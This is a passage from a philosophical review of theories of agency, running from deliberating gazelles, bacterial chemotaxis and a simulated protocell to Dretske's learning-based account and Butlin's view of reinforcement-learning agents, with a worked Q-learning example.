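The lawnmower argument has a more basic problem. Mayr himself distinguished the evolutionary causes of behaviour from its immediate causes. A warbler may leave tonight because the days have shortened, the weather has turned cold and its body has responded. Natural selection explains why warblers respond to such things. Both explanations can be true, so the evolutionary explanation gives us no reason to deny that the warbler caused its own departure. Similarly, an engineer who programs a lawnmower does not operate it. If the mower is not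 an agent, there must be some other reason, such as that its standard is its owner's.

### Gazelles that deliberate

Desmond proposes that agents deliberate. His model is a judge deciding on a sentence, which he explains through the statue of Justice. Her blindfold stands for an outcome that nobody has fixed in advance, her scales for weighing, and her sword for a decision. A judge in a show trial has a goal but does not deliberate. A judge who must reduce the sentence by 25% for three mitigating factors and by 30% for four is only calculating, and the deliberating was done by whoever wrote the rules.

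Desmond's example from nature is a gazelle grazing as a lion approaches. One inherited mechanism makes it eat and another makes it flee, and at some distance the two are evenly matched. He compares this with symmetry breaking in physics. A very hot piece of iron has no preferred magnetic direction, but as it cools, each region settles into one, although nothing outside the iron determines which. In the same way, the gazelle's inherited goals leave open what it will do, and Desmond concludes that the gazelle itself causes the outcome.

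A rock balanced on a cliff edge might also seem to qualify, since it can fall either way until the wind tips it. A later version of *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* answers that Newton's laws already determine how the rock will fall. But physical laws govern the gazelle as well, and Desmond accepts that its decision may be fully determined. He also says that a random choice would not be deliberation. He is therefore using different rival explanations for the two cases, physics for the rock and natural selection for the gazelle. He defends this by arguing that agency is an explanatory concept, so we should ask which explanation best fits a particular behaviour.

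This makes evidence of agency hard to distinguish from gaps in our knowledge. Peahens respond to at least six visible features of a peacock and to the vibration of his feathers. They nearly always reject males with too few eyespots, but researchers have not found any single feature that guarantees acceptance. In 2023 Desmond attributed agency to peahens because he thought they were pickier than natural selection would lead us to expect. He conceded that a newly discovered cue might change this conclusion. The later version is more cautious, since a peahen might be responding to an inherited combination of cues. If biologists found the combination, Desmond could fairly say that they had corrected a mistake. Until then, much of the case for peahens' agency is that nobody has explained their preferences in another way.

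It is also unclear how deliberation differs from competition between mechanisms. The psychologist Edward Reed proposed that intentions emerge when cycles of perception and action compete. In *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, Segundo-Ortin (2020) objected that Reed did not explain the conditions under which they compete. In Desmond's later version, the most strongly activated mechanism carries the most weight in settling the competition. But an engineer could build a lawnmower in which cutting the grass competed with recharging the battery in the same way. Desmond would answer that the engineer had decided the result in advance. If so, the history of the mechanism, rather than the weighing, distinguishes the gazelle from the mower.

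### Whether bacteria and plants could deliberate

Desmond's use of "deliberation" does not rule out bacteria or plants, because he does not require thought or even a nervous system. *E. coli* has several kinds of receptor, one of which draws it towards the amino acid serine but drives it away from the amino acid leucine. When signals conflict, bacteria can pause. The receptors also form clusters in which the state of one affects the output of all. Desmond takes this as a sign that bacteria can be in the kind of balanced state his model requires.

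He leaves open whether the bacteria deliberate, because natural selection may also have shaped how they resolve the conflict. To find out, researchers would need to learn what makes individual bacteria go one way or another. He hopes that microfluidic devices, which control conditions over distances of micrometres, will help.

Leaves provide a plant example, though Desmond does not work through one. A plant has to open the pores in its leaves to take in carbon dioxide, but it loses water through them. On a hot, dry day, its need for carbon dioxide conflicts with its need to save water, and it may partly close the pores. It doesn't need a brain to balance the two, so the model does not exclude plants. Whether the plant deliberates would again depend on how far natural selection has fixed the balance.

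So Desmond's model sets the wrong condition for agency, rather than one that is too strict. Bacteria constantly receive conflicting signals, and natural selection has probably shaped some of their responses. If a population evolved a reliable way to resolve these conflicts, its members would be better at getting what they need, but Desmond's model would give us less reason to call them agents.

Under the model, two identical bacteria could also differ in whether they have a claim to be deciding for themselves. If one inherited its arrangement of receptors and the other acquired the same arrangement by an accident of growth, only the second would have that claim. It would be better to keep Desmond's idea that a whole organism balances competing demands, but drop the requirement that natural selection did not determine how it balances them. The balancing would then be a rich form of repertoire,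 and whether a bacterium had it would depend on how the bacterium works now.

### Life as agency

Rosslenbroich and colleagues reject the idea that agency begins only with selection. They write, "There is no life without agency." They define agency as the overall autonomous activity by which an organism maintains its life functions, establishes and defends its relative autonomy, and operates in its environment. They distinguish five levels, which shade into one another:

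- Organismic agency is the basic activity of staying alive, such as running a metabolism and making proteins.
- Ontogenetic agency is growth and maturation.
- Directed agency is behaviour towards something in the environment, including reflexes and instincts.
- Directed agency with extended flexibility includes choosing between ways to reach a goal, as a lion does when it hunts.
- Agency with a preconceived goal includes planning for a situation that has not yet arisen, which humans do far more than other animals.

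Rosslenbroich and colleagues include the lowest level mainly because staying alive takes constant work. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, which they keep breaking down and rebuilding. Rosslenbroich and colleagues cite an estimate that a resting human body turns over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP an hour, and up to 30 during intense exercise. They also count a heart that beats for a lifetime and a plant that grows upwards against gravity. They disagree with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, who reserves agency for the processes that manage an organism's dealings with its environment and excludes those that build and maintain the organism.

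On their view, step 2 is false, because a heartbeat is something the organism does without selecting it. They would also reject step 5. The protocell may never select anything, but it works to maintain itself, so they would call it an agent.

This disagreement is mostly about the word "agent", and no further observation of the protocell would settle whether to call it one. Both sides can accept that the protocell builds its membrane, must do work to keep going, and does not choose between alternatives. Rosslenbroich and colleagues themselves say that the lowest level involves no external direction or major goal. They place reflexes "without any decision" at the third level and full choice between options at the fourth, though they allow that bacteria make decisions in a primitive way.

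One side contrasts an organism's own activity with what outside forces do to it, and the other contrasts what an organism selects with what goes on in it regardless. A heartbeat is the organism's own activity, but the organism doesn't select it. Ordinary English doesn't favour either contrast, since we say that a person digests her lunch but don't treat digestion as something she chooses to do.

Even on the broader use of "agency", a process can meet a standard without being something the organism does. Rosslenbroich and colleagues contrast a trout swimming against the current with the water, which follows the path of least resistance. Osmosis is much more like the water than the trout. They would also need a reason other than meeting a standard to say that a patient under anaesthetic is acting when a surgeon takes out his appendix.

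Part of the disagreement is factual, however. It concerns what biologists can explain, so agreeing on a definition would not settle it. Rosslenbroich and colleagues regard life as a distinct kind of reality and set agency apart from causal explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, criticise the related claim that neither natural selection nor the mechanisms of physiology and development can explain agency. They call this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

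Rosslenbroich and colleagues also hold that agency requires at least a functioning cell. This requirement does not follow from their claim that all life involves agency, because nonliving things could be agents too. A machine that selected its actions by its own standards would be a counterexample to the requirement, even if every living thing were an agent.

There is still a practical reason to use "agency" more narrowly. If metabolism is enough for agency, asking what the simplest agents have in common amounts to asking what makes something alive. We would then need another word for what a bacterium does, and a bare protocell cannot do, when its internal state determines whether it runs or tumbles.

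## How organisms are said to join the two conditions

A hypothetical bacterium needs sugar but does not respond to it. Several interacting chemical rhythms inside the cell determine whether it swims towards light or away from it. The same light can have either effect, depending on the state of the whole cell, so the bacterium selects what it does. It also has a standard of its own, because it will starve unless it finds sugar. But its need for sugar does not influence the rhythms, so it can reach sugar only by luck.

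This bacterium meets both conditions for agency but not the linking requirement, because its standard does not guide what it selects. Anyone who thinks the two conditions are enough must either accept it as an agent or explain why it could not exist.

A process can help meet an organism's need without being guided by that need. Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease is outside on a freezing night. Her tremor and her shivering each produce a little heat, which helps keep her temperature in the range her body needs. But she would have the tremor in a warm room too, whereas she shivers because she is cold and stops once she is warm. Her body's need for warmth therefore guides the shivering but not the tremor. Shivering is still not an action, because she doesn't select it.

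### One organisation behind three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted more than a checklist of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They also offered what they call a generative definition, which describes a type of organisation that would produce all three. In its short form, it says that an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment, according to norms that its own conditions for survival establish. The longer form has two parts:

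- The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network and helps to keep at least one other going, and any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
- The system changes the constraints on how it and its environment interact, and this change helps to maintain some of the processes in the network.

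A cell shows how the three conditions are supposed to follow. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Whatever takes part in this mutual support belongs to the cell, which gives the cell its individuality. Sugar outside the cell is not part of it because the sugar does not depend on the cell. The cell has standards because the mutual support can fail, so the reactions must happen in certain ways for the cell to continue. And it has to act because it uses up matter and energy that it can get only from outside. One of the simplest examples of such action is pumping ions through the membrane to keep the concentrations inside within safe limits.

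The weakest step is the one from needing to act to acting. Needing to find food does not give a cell a means of swimming. Perhaps only the cells that could regulate their exchanges survived, but then the loss of the other cells explains this ability, and self-maintenance alone does not.

The second part of the definition has a different problem. It does not require anything to guide the change. The tremor of the woman on the doorstep warms her slightly, which helps maintain the processes in her body. Read literally, this part of the definition would make her tremor an action on cold nights. Barandiaran and colleagues clearly don't intend this. Their short form uses the phrase "according to", and they reserve the word "regulation" for changes that a system makes to satisfy a norm. They also say that the organisation from which the norms emerge determines how the system changes its exchanges.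 So they accept the linking requirement, but their definition of "adaptive" leaves it out.

In 2015 Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio tied behaviour more closely to the organisation it maintains. Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that, on their account, a cell consists of constraints that produce and maintain one another. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as a membrane channels the flow of molecules. Some constraints have the function of regulating the cell's exchanges with its environment, and agency consists in what those constraints do. The usual example is a bacterium's flagellum, the long filament it rotates to swim. The bacterium builds the flagellum and uses it to reach the food it needs to keep building its parts.

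But this mutual dependence is not guidance either. A cell could cling to a rock and have a flagellum that beats at the same rate all day, drawing fresh water past the cell. The cell makes the flagellum and the beating feeds the cell, but the flagellum would beat the same way if the cell were starving or the water were poisonous. Moreno and Mossio themselves also require a living system to be adaptive, meaning that it changes what it does to deal with disturbances. Only adaptive behaviour could satisfy the linking requirement.

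### How a bacterium finds food

The standard example of the link in a simple organism is chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, as in the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*. Receptors on the cell's surface detect a chemical such as sugar, and the cell compares the current concentration with the concentration a moment earlier. It tends to keep running if the concentration has risen and to tumble if it has fallen.

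The cell compares concentrations at different times rather than in different places. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own movement through space and encounters only a series of stronger and weaker concentrations, which change as its flagella turn. This is enough for it to find food. Suppose that half of its runs happen to point towards the sugar and last two seconds on average, while the other half point away and last one. After 100 runs, the bacterium will have swum towards the sugar for about 100 seconds and away from it for about 50.

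This description leaves out what sugar does for the cell. Two bacteria could therefore behave alike around sugar for different reasons. In a receptor-driven bacterium, the receptors control the flagella regardless of the state of the metabolism. A metabolism-driven bacterium tumbles less when its energy production is rising, whatever the cause.

An experimenter could tell the two bacteria apart by adding a chemical that fits the receptors but neither cell can digest. The receptor-driven bacterium would swim towards the chemical and stay near it until it starved. The metabolism-driven bacterium would show no preference for the chemical, because it would not raise the cell's energy production.

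Of the examples Barandiaran and colleagues list, only a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets all three of their conditions. They explain in a note that this dependence matters because a subsystem that regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the agent is in, acts on the agent like an external constraint. By this reasoning, receptors that work independently of a bacterium's metabolism steer it much as a current would.

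The difference also affects whether the bacterium selects anything. Apart from random tumbles, the receptor-driven bacterium always responds in the same way to the same change in sugar, so it has no repertoire. The metabolism-driven one may seek sugar when it is starving and ignore it when it has plenty, because extra sugar then no longer raises its energy production. Here, the influence of metabolism on behavior gives the cell both a repertoire and a link to its own standard. A bacterium can still have one without the other, as does the one whose internal rhythms respond only to light.

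The need for sugar does explain why the receptor-driven bacterium swims, but the need is that of its ancestors, which survived by swimming towards sugar. If this bacterium lost the ability to digest sugar, its own needs would change but its swimming would not. Burge could accept this link through ancestors, because he does not require agents to generate their norms. But the link does not connect what the bacterium does with a standard that the bacterium itself generates.

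An influence from metabolism is not always enough. Suppose a starving cell runs so low on energy that its flagella stop turning, and it happens to stop in a patch of sugar. Lack of food has made it stay where the food is, but it would have stopped in a patch of poison too. As with Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by this desire that he loses his grip, the right sort of cause produces the right result by accident.

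Guidance therefore seems to require that the process that generates the standard influences what the system selects, and that this influence tends to help the system meet the standard across a range of conditions. Metabolism-driven swimming satisfies both requirements. In receptor-driven swimming, metabolism doesn't influence what the cell selects, and in the exhausted cell its influence helps only by chance.

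Real bacteria need not match either of the two imaginary bacteria exactly. Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments confirming that many species use some form of chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. *E. coli* probably falls somewhere between the two, since Potter and Mitchell report that it responds differently to the same chemical stimulus depending on its metabolic state.

### A simulated cell

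Barandiaran and Egbert built their simulation because earlier models had separated establishing norms from following them. In some models, the programmer set the limits within which the simulated organism could survive, then studied how its behaviour kept it inside them. In others, the limits emerged from simulated chemistry, but the models included no behaviour that responded to them.

Their own model starts with chemistry. A is the concentration of the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A combine with one unit of F to make three units of A, so A promotes its own production. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. With the rates that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes as follows:

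dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term represents growth, the second the backward reaction and the third decay. If F stays at 1.4 and A starts above about 1.76, A settles at 7.57 and the cell survives. If A starts lower, it shrinks to zero and the cell dies. If F stays below about 1.1, A shrinks to zero wherever it starts. Barandiaran and Egbert set these thresholds only indirectly, by choosing the reactions and their rates.

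They then divide the possible states of the cell into regions:

| Region | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food concentration stays the same |
| Precarious | It dies if the food concentration stays the same, but a rise could save it |
| Terminal | It is still alive, but no possible rise could save it |
| Dead | A is zero |

A cell with A at 4 and F at 1, for example, is in the precarious region. According to the equation, A will fall, but the cell would recover if F rose to 1.2 before A dropped to about 2.4. The terminal region exists because food can enter a cell only at a limited rate. In a protocell, the membrane might let it through too slowly.

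For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call the pattern of these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a small increase because it has time to recover, while a cell with little of either needs a much larger one. The field therefore measures by degrees how badly the cell is doing, and its values depend on the chemistry even when the cell has no way to move. This counts against Di Paolo's view that conditions can be better or worse for a cell by degrees only if the cell has adaptivity.

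Barandiaran and Egbert next give the cell a way to swim, modelled on *E. coli*, in a two-dimensional space with the most food at the centre. Every 0.01 units of time, the program calculates how much F has changed and adds a small random error. If the result is zero or more, the cell runs. Otherwise it tumbles, unless it has just tumbled.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's illustration, three cells start at different distances from the centre. One drifts slightly the wrong way, then turns towards the food too late and dies. Another swims away from the food for a while before reaching the viable region, strays out of it and returns. They describe both cells' detours as mistakes. The third cell also survives.

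In a simpler version, the cell always swims straight towards the food. Barandiaran and Egbert use this version to divide the precarious region into an adaptive part, where cells can save themselves by swimming, and a futile part, where they are too close to death or too far from food to do so. A cell in the futile part still follows its norm when it swims towards food, even though it will die. This seems right, since an agent can do what it ought to and still fail.

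By their test, behaviour follows a norm if the system itself drives the behaviour and the effect correlates positively with the normative field. This is a good test of whether behaviour matches a standard, but not of whether the standard guides it. A cell that always swims north would pass the test in a pond where the food happens to lie there, even though it would swim north just as steadily if the food were in the south.

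Barandiaran and Egbert recognise a version of this problem in their model. The simulated cell responds to F and never to A, so the state of its metabolism does not affect where it swims. It does well only because more food is always better in this model. They say that a system like this can follow a norm "blindly", and doubt that it is an agent. They add that it may lack interactional asymmetry, since its environment drives its swimming, and that a single self-promoting reaction may not be enough to make it an individual. The simulation therefore shows how chemistry can generate a standard and how behaviour can match it, but not how the standard could guide the behaviour.

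They suggest making the swimming depend on A, or on A and F together. Metabolism would then influence what the cell does, as in the metabolism-driven bacterium. Barandiaran and Egbert had already worked on such models, but with cruder limits of survival, such as the point at which the membrane bursts.

They also say that norms have no causal effect, because a norm is a fact about what would happen to the cell in different conditions. This is compatible with the linking requirement, which doesn't need the norm itself to turn a flagellum. A drop in energy production can do that, and the norm is a measure of how well that same energy production is going. The norm guides the cell in the sense that the process that generates it does.

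### Self-maintenance or the pursuit of goals

Fulda thinks that a scientific account of agency must show how agency fits into the physical world of causes, and must also show that goals explain something those causes leave unexplained. In his view, the organisational account of Barandiaran and colleagues, and of Moreno and Mossio, does the first but not the second.

He contrasts it with an approach that the philosopher Denis Walsh developed, which defines agency by how a system behaves across changing conditions. A system has a goal if it tends to reach and keep a certain state despite disturbances, by changing what it does. A cheetah that turns left after a gazelle would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. More generally, a system does M in order to reach G if two things are true:

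- If reaching G had required something other than M, the system would have done that instead.
- If the system had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

Fulda argues that the causes of a movement explain how it happened, but not why the system would have used other means in different circumstances. A biologist might answer that a full enough description of the cheetah's nervous system would explain that too. Fulda can reply that it would not explain what the cheetah has in common with an amoeba hunting a paramecium. The amoeba has no nerves or legs, but it also adjusts its pursuit as its prey tries to escape.

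This approach requires behaviour to suit a goal in many different conditions, which supplies what the exhausted cell lacked. It also makes the link between having a goal and following it automatic. Nothing counts as having a goal unless its behaviour responds to what the goal requires, so a bare protocell would have no goals.

Fulda mainly objects that the organisational account identifies goals with whatever maintains the system. An animal that fails to catch an insect has failed at something, but it usually survives. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulation is a partial answer, since their cell can fail by degrees and recover. But the normative field is zero throughout the viable region, so their model does not explain why a well-fed frog fails when it misses a fly. They allow that a state that looks viable might be precarious in a more detailed model, and in a model that included the frog's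 future hunger, the miss might be a small failure. This approach would be harder to extend to goals that have nothing to do with survival.

All of these count as goals under the behavioural approach, but it is hard to explain under that approach what makes them the system's own. Fulda calls a bacterium's goals intrinsic in the sense that they are "immanent to its gross ecological dynamics". He means that they belong to the overall pattern of its interactions with its surroundings, not that they are inside the bacterium. For example, glucose is food only in relation to an organism that can use it.

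However, a guided missile that follows a swerving aircraft shows the same sort of pattern as the cheetah. Fulda says the missile's goal is extrinsic because its designers determined it. That may be right, but the missile's flight doesn't show it. To distinguish the missile's goal from the cheetah's, he has to appeal to where the goal came from or how the system works inside, and his definition of a goal includes neither.

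Patterns of behaviour can also leave the goal unclear. In ordinary water, the receptor-driven bacterium's behaviour fits two goals, finding food and keeping its receptors stimulated. These goals conflict when someone adds the decoy, and the bacterium then pursues the one that does it no good. Its metabolism gives us a reason to say that it has gone wrong, whereas if behaviour alone determined its goal, we could just as well say that it had succeeded.

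Fulda proposes to combine the two approaches, defining agency by the pattern of goal-directed behaviour and using self-maintenance to explain how organisms produce that pattern. Physicists similarly define viscosity by how a fluid resists flowing, so honey, water and milk all have it despite their different molecules. The molecules explain how each fluid comes to be viscous.

The analogy with viscosity works well for the flexibility of behaviour. It works less well for the ownership of goals, because a system can pursue goals derived from someone else, and viscosity has no equivalent distinction. If the difference between a system's own goals and derived ones is part of agency, the definition has to include whatever makes that difference. A better combination would use self-maintenance to explain where the standard comes from, and flexible behaviour to explain what it takes for the standard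 to guide selection.

*From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic, 2020) also draws on both approaches. Djedovic defines natural agency as the capacity of certain systems to act in accordance with their own norms, which could mean either matching the norms or responding to them. But Djedovic also describes agents as biasing their repertoires in pursuit of their goals, which suggests guidance. Djedovic argues that even the most sophisticated theory of how living things organise and maintain themselves cannot fully describe the normative side of what they do.

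Djedovic distinguishes simple agents, which respond directly to what their surroundings offer, from cognitive agents, which can act on how they *take* the world to be, whether or not they are right. Given this distinction, a bacterium that chases the decoy, an indigestible chemical, does badly by the standard of its metabolism but need not have mistaken the chemical for sugar.

### Whether the link requires life

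Barandiaran and colleagues think that habits and patterns of brain activity could form self-sustaining networks, as metabolism does. They therefore hold that being alive is not necessary for agency, though it is enough, at least when an organism has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

A simulated robot can illustrate how a habit might sustain itself. Suppose the robot's program strengthens any connection between a sensation and a movement that the robot repeats, and lets the others fade. If the robot turns left when it sees a light, and this brings the light back into view, it will turn left again, and the connection will get stronger each time. The habit is precarious because it would fade if the robot stopped repeating it. Theorists use "sensorimotor autonomy" for the idea that an agent's patterns of sensing and moving can form a self-maintaining identity, distinct from that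 of its metabolism.

The habit has a standard in the same thin sense as a cell does, since some conditions allow the habit to continue and others would end it. But the robot can repeat a movement without selecting it. The habit would meet the linking requirement only if threats to it changed what the robot does in ways that tended to preserve the habit. For instance, if someone covered the light, the robot might search for another one. If it kept turning left until the connection faded, the habit would still have a standard, but that standard would not guide the robot's actions.

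People's habits raise a further difficulty. When a woman who is trying to stop biting her nails bites them, she succeeds by the habit's standard but fails by her own. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that a person contains several self-maintaining organisations, some inside others, and that her own standards come from a large network of habits rather than any single one. This is plausible, but it is much harder to say what would count as the end of such a network than to say when a cell is dead, so the network's standard is also harder to identify.

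Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some agents are not themselves alive but have living parts. She starts from systems made up of a person and a device, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers made famous in their 1998 article on the extended mind. For example, a blind man may use a sensory substitution device that turns camera images into touches on his skin. What he feels affects how he moves the camera, which affects what he feels next. Tomczyk argues that when a person and a device continuously influence each other, they form a single system that sets its own boundaries, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. Such a system would therefore meet the three conditions from 2009, even though the man is its only living part.

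Tomczyk accepts that the man is responsible for meeting all three conditions. He has the intentions, for example, and the device has none. She replies that the processes that carry out the activity extend across the whole system, and that it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative and control are.

It does seem to matter under the definition that goes with the three conditions. Neither the man nor the device depends on the other to continue existing. If he takes the device off, his body keeps itself going as before, and the device decays no faster. The loop between his movements and the touches on his skin does stop, so the loop might be a self-sustaining habit of the kind Barandiaran and colleagues allow. But then the agent, if there is one, is a pattern of activity and not the man plus the device.

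Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups, drawing on the idea that people who coordinate can jointly give meaning to what they do. A sports club is a good candidate. It cannot continue without members, and when membership falls it might lower its fees, advertise or merge with another club. Its need for members helps guide which actions it selects. The club can also outlast all its founders, much as a body outlasts many of its cells.

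One objection to counting the club as an agent is that its survival may matter only because its members want it to survive. If they all lost interest and the club closed, it isn't clear that anything would have gone badly, whereas a starving bacterium is doing badly whether or not anyone wants it to live. Arguing instead that the members do all the selecting would be riskier, because cells do all the work in an animal's body, and few people conclude that only the cells are agents.

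If Tomczyk is right about groups, an agent does not have to be alive as a whole. It doesn't follow that there could be agents without any living parts, and she says that the living parts ensure that her systems meet the conditions. She also expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever makes one, will function just like a living organism without being biologically alive. The club example cannot support this prediction, because the club depends on its living members to notice when membership falls.

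## Learning from consequences as a source of both conditions

A bird that pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste will probably peck at the next one it sees. Some philosophers think that agency depends on results changing behavior in this way, whether or not the change helps the bird survive. If that is right, learning could supply both conditions for agency, because it shapes which actions the bird selects and provides a standard for whether they went well. It might do the same for a machine with no living parts.

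### Dretske on thought and behaviour

Fred Dretske wanted to show how a thought can explain what somebody does when nerves and muscles already seem to explain it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce his answer with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. One explanation is that a metal strip in a thermostat bent and closed a circuit, which Dretske calls the triggering cause. But this doesn't explain why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house. That would be the structuring cause, which explains why the system responds this way rather than another.

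Dretske thinks that when we explain an action by someone's reasons, we give a structuring cause. He needs cases in which nobody wired an internal state to the movement it causes, and he finds them in learning. When a red pellet is in front of a bird, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. At first this state does not cause pecking. But the bird pecks at various things as it explores, the red pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking.

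The connection forms because the state indicates red pellets, which means that it reliably occurs when they are there. In the same sense, a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have paid off. Butlin puts the theory as three conditions, which together make a type of output an action:

- An internal state of the system goes together with some feature of the environment.
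- The system learns to produce outputs of this type when it is in that state.
- It learns to do so partly because the state goes together with that feature.

Once the bird has learned, the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief. If a red bead then triggers the state, the bird has made a mistake, which would not have been true before learning because the state had no function yet.

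Dretske contrasts such cases with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Botanists say that it changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007) quotes Dretske's requirement for agency, "The thinking must explain the doing", and his objection that the plants would change colour even if this attracted no pollinators. But the bird would probably stop pecking if the pellets began to make it sick.

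Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that plants also learn and remember. If they are right, some plants might meet Dretske's conditions, but the gilia's change of colour would count as an action only if the plant had learned it.

### Dennett's objection

Dretske's remark about pollinators is true of one plant in one summer but probably false of the species, because natural selection might not have preserved the colour change if it had never attracted pollinators. Dennett (1991) pressed Dretske on this point in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. As Butlin reports the objection, it is unclear why learning must establish the connection between the environment, the internal state and the behaviour when evolution or design could.

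A second bird might hatch ready to peck at red pellets because its ancestors ate better when they did. Both birds have the same internal state connected to pecking, and in both the connection exists because the state indicates food. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first bird acts when it pecks.

Butlin considers two replies. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and the gilia would be agents. He admits that this is unsatisfying, and it does seem to defend the requirement only by pointing to its convenient results. The second is that agents need autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning some independence from the information that went into making them. He thinks a full defence would need more than this, and he grants Dretske the requirement for the sake of argument.

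The processes that shaped the two birds' behaviour also differ in precision. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on programs that engineers develop by simulated evolution. These methods ignore which situations an individual program meets during its lifetime and what it does in them. Natural selection is similarly crude. If a gazelle escapes a cheetah because of one well-timed turn, natural selection can only favour whatever the gazelle passes on to its offspring, while learning can strengthen that particular turn.

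The first bird's connection therefore depends on what happened after its own pecks, whereas the second bird's depends on what happened to other birds. This difference matters to anyone who thinks agents must generate their own standards, but it doesn't show that the second bird isn't acting when it pecks.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects to the appeal to history itself. When we ask why someone opened a window, we want to know what she wanted and believed, not how she learned. Ludwig adds that we could still explain her behaviour by her reasons even if we were convinced that she had existed for only five minutes, which Dretske has to deny.

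### An image classifier that meets Dretske's conditions

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In each training step, the network receives a picture and gives every category a probability. It then receives the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to make the correct answer more likely. After enough pictures, one pattern of activity tends to occur when a picture contains a panda, and this pattern causes the output "panda". Training preserved the weights that produce this result because the pattern indicates pandas.

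AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it only performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal. Someone could still accept Dretske's theory and call AlexNet a very simple agent. Butlin's objection rests partly on the oddness of that conclusion, but he also identifies something that AlexNet could never learn from its training.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which a system receives examples of inputs with their correct outputs and has to find a function that approximates the one connecting them. The feedback specifies what the right output would have been. The system's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so if AlexNet mistakes a panda for a brown bear, the next picture is the same as if it had been right.

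Reinforcement learning differs in both respects. After each output, called an action, the system receives a number called a reward, but nobody tells it which action would have been best. The action also helps determine the next input, called a state. The system has to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the most total reward. An action that brings no immediate reward may be the best one because of the state it leads to.

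### How an action gets credit for what follows

A well-known reinforcement learning system from 2015, DQN, learned to play Atari games about as well as people do. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN uses a method called Q-learning, in which Q(s, a) is the total reward that the system can expect after taking action a in state s. The system starts with poor estimates of these values. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

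R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, which is R plus the discounted estimate for a′.

An example game has two rooms. In the first, the system can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth 0 points, which lets it into the second room. A chest in the second room is worth 10 points, and opening it ends the game. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system changes an estimate by half the error each time.

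| Game | Action | Temporal-difference error | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the coin | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Take the coin | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Pick up the key | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| | Open the chest | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 4 | Pick up the key | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| | Open the chest | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

The coin still has a higher estimate than the key at the start of games 3 and 4, so the system has to experiment occasionally. By the end of game 4, the key's estimate is higher, although picking up the key has never earned a point. The chest's reward first raised the estimate for opening the chest, and part of that value then passed back to the key. With more practice, the estimates approach 1 for the coin, 10 for the chest and 9 for the key.

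If γ were 0, the middle term would disappear, the key would stay at 0, and the system would learn to take the coin. AlexNet's training has no equivalent of the middle term.

### The instrumental view

The key has instrumental value, which is the value of an output for what it makes possible later. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets a definition with two parts:

- At least some of what it does depends on the inputs it receives, and this selectivity comes from a process that includes learning.
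- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

The learning itself must be sensitive to instrumental value. It isn't enough for a system to learn and also behave instrumentally. A robot programmed to cross one particular maze takes turnings because of where they lead, but it has learned nothing. A planning program given a complete model of its environment by a programmer fails for the same reason.

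Learning can meet the second part of the definition in different ways. R-Max builds tables of which state follows each action and how much reward each state brings, then calculates several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, without recording where actions lead. The key would get a high average even though the program doesn't represent that the key leads to the second room. Butlin counts both systems as agents because the consequences of their actions influence what they learn.

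Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model to look ahead can perform something like action for reasons. This helps with another of Ludwig's objections to Dretske. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske has trouble explaining this because he ties the content of a belief to the movement it came to cause. An entry in R-Max's tables is not tied to a particular movement in this way. For example, the fact that the key leads to the second room counts in favour of picking it up if the room contains 10 points, and against it if the room contains a trap.

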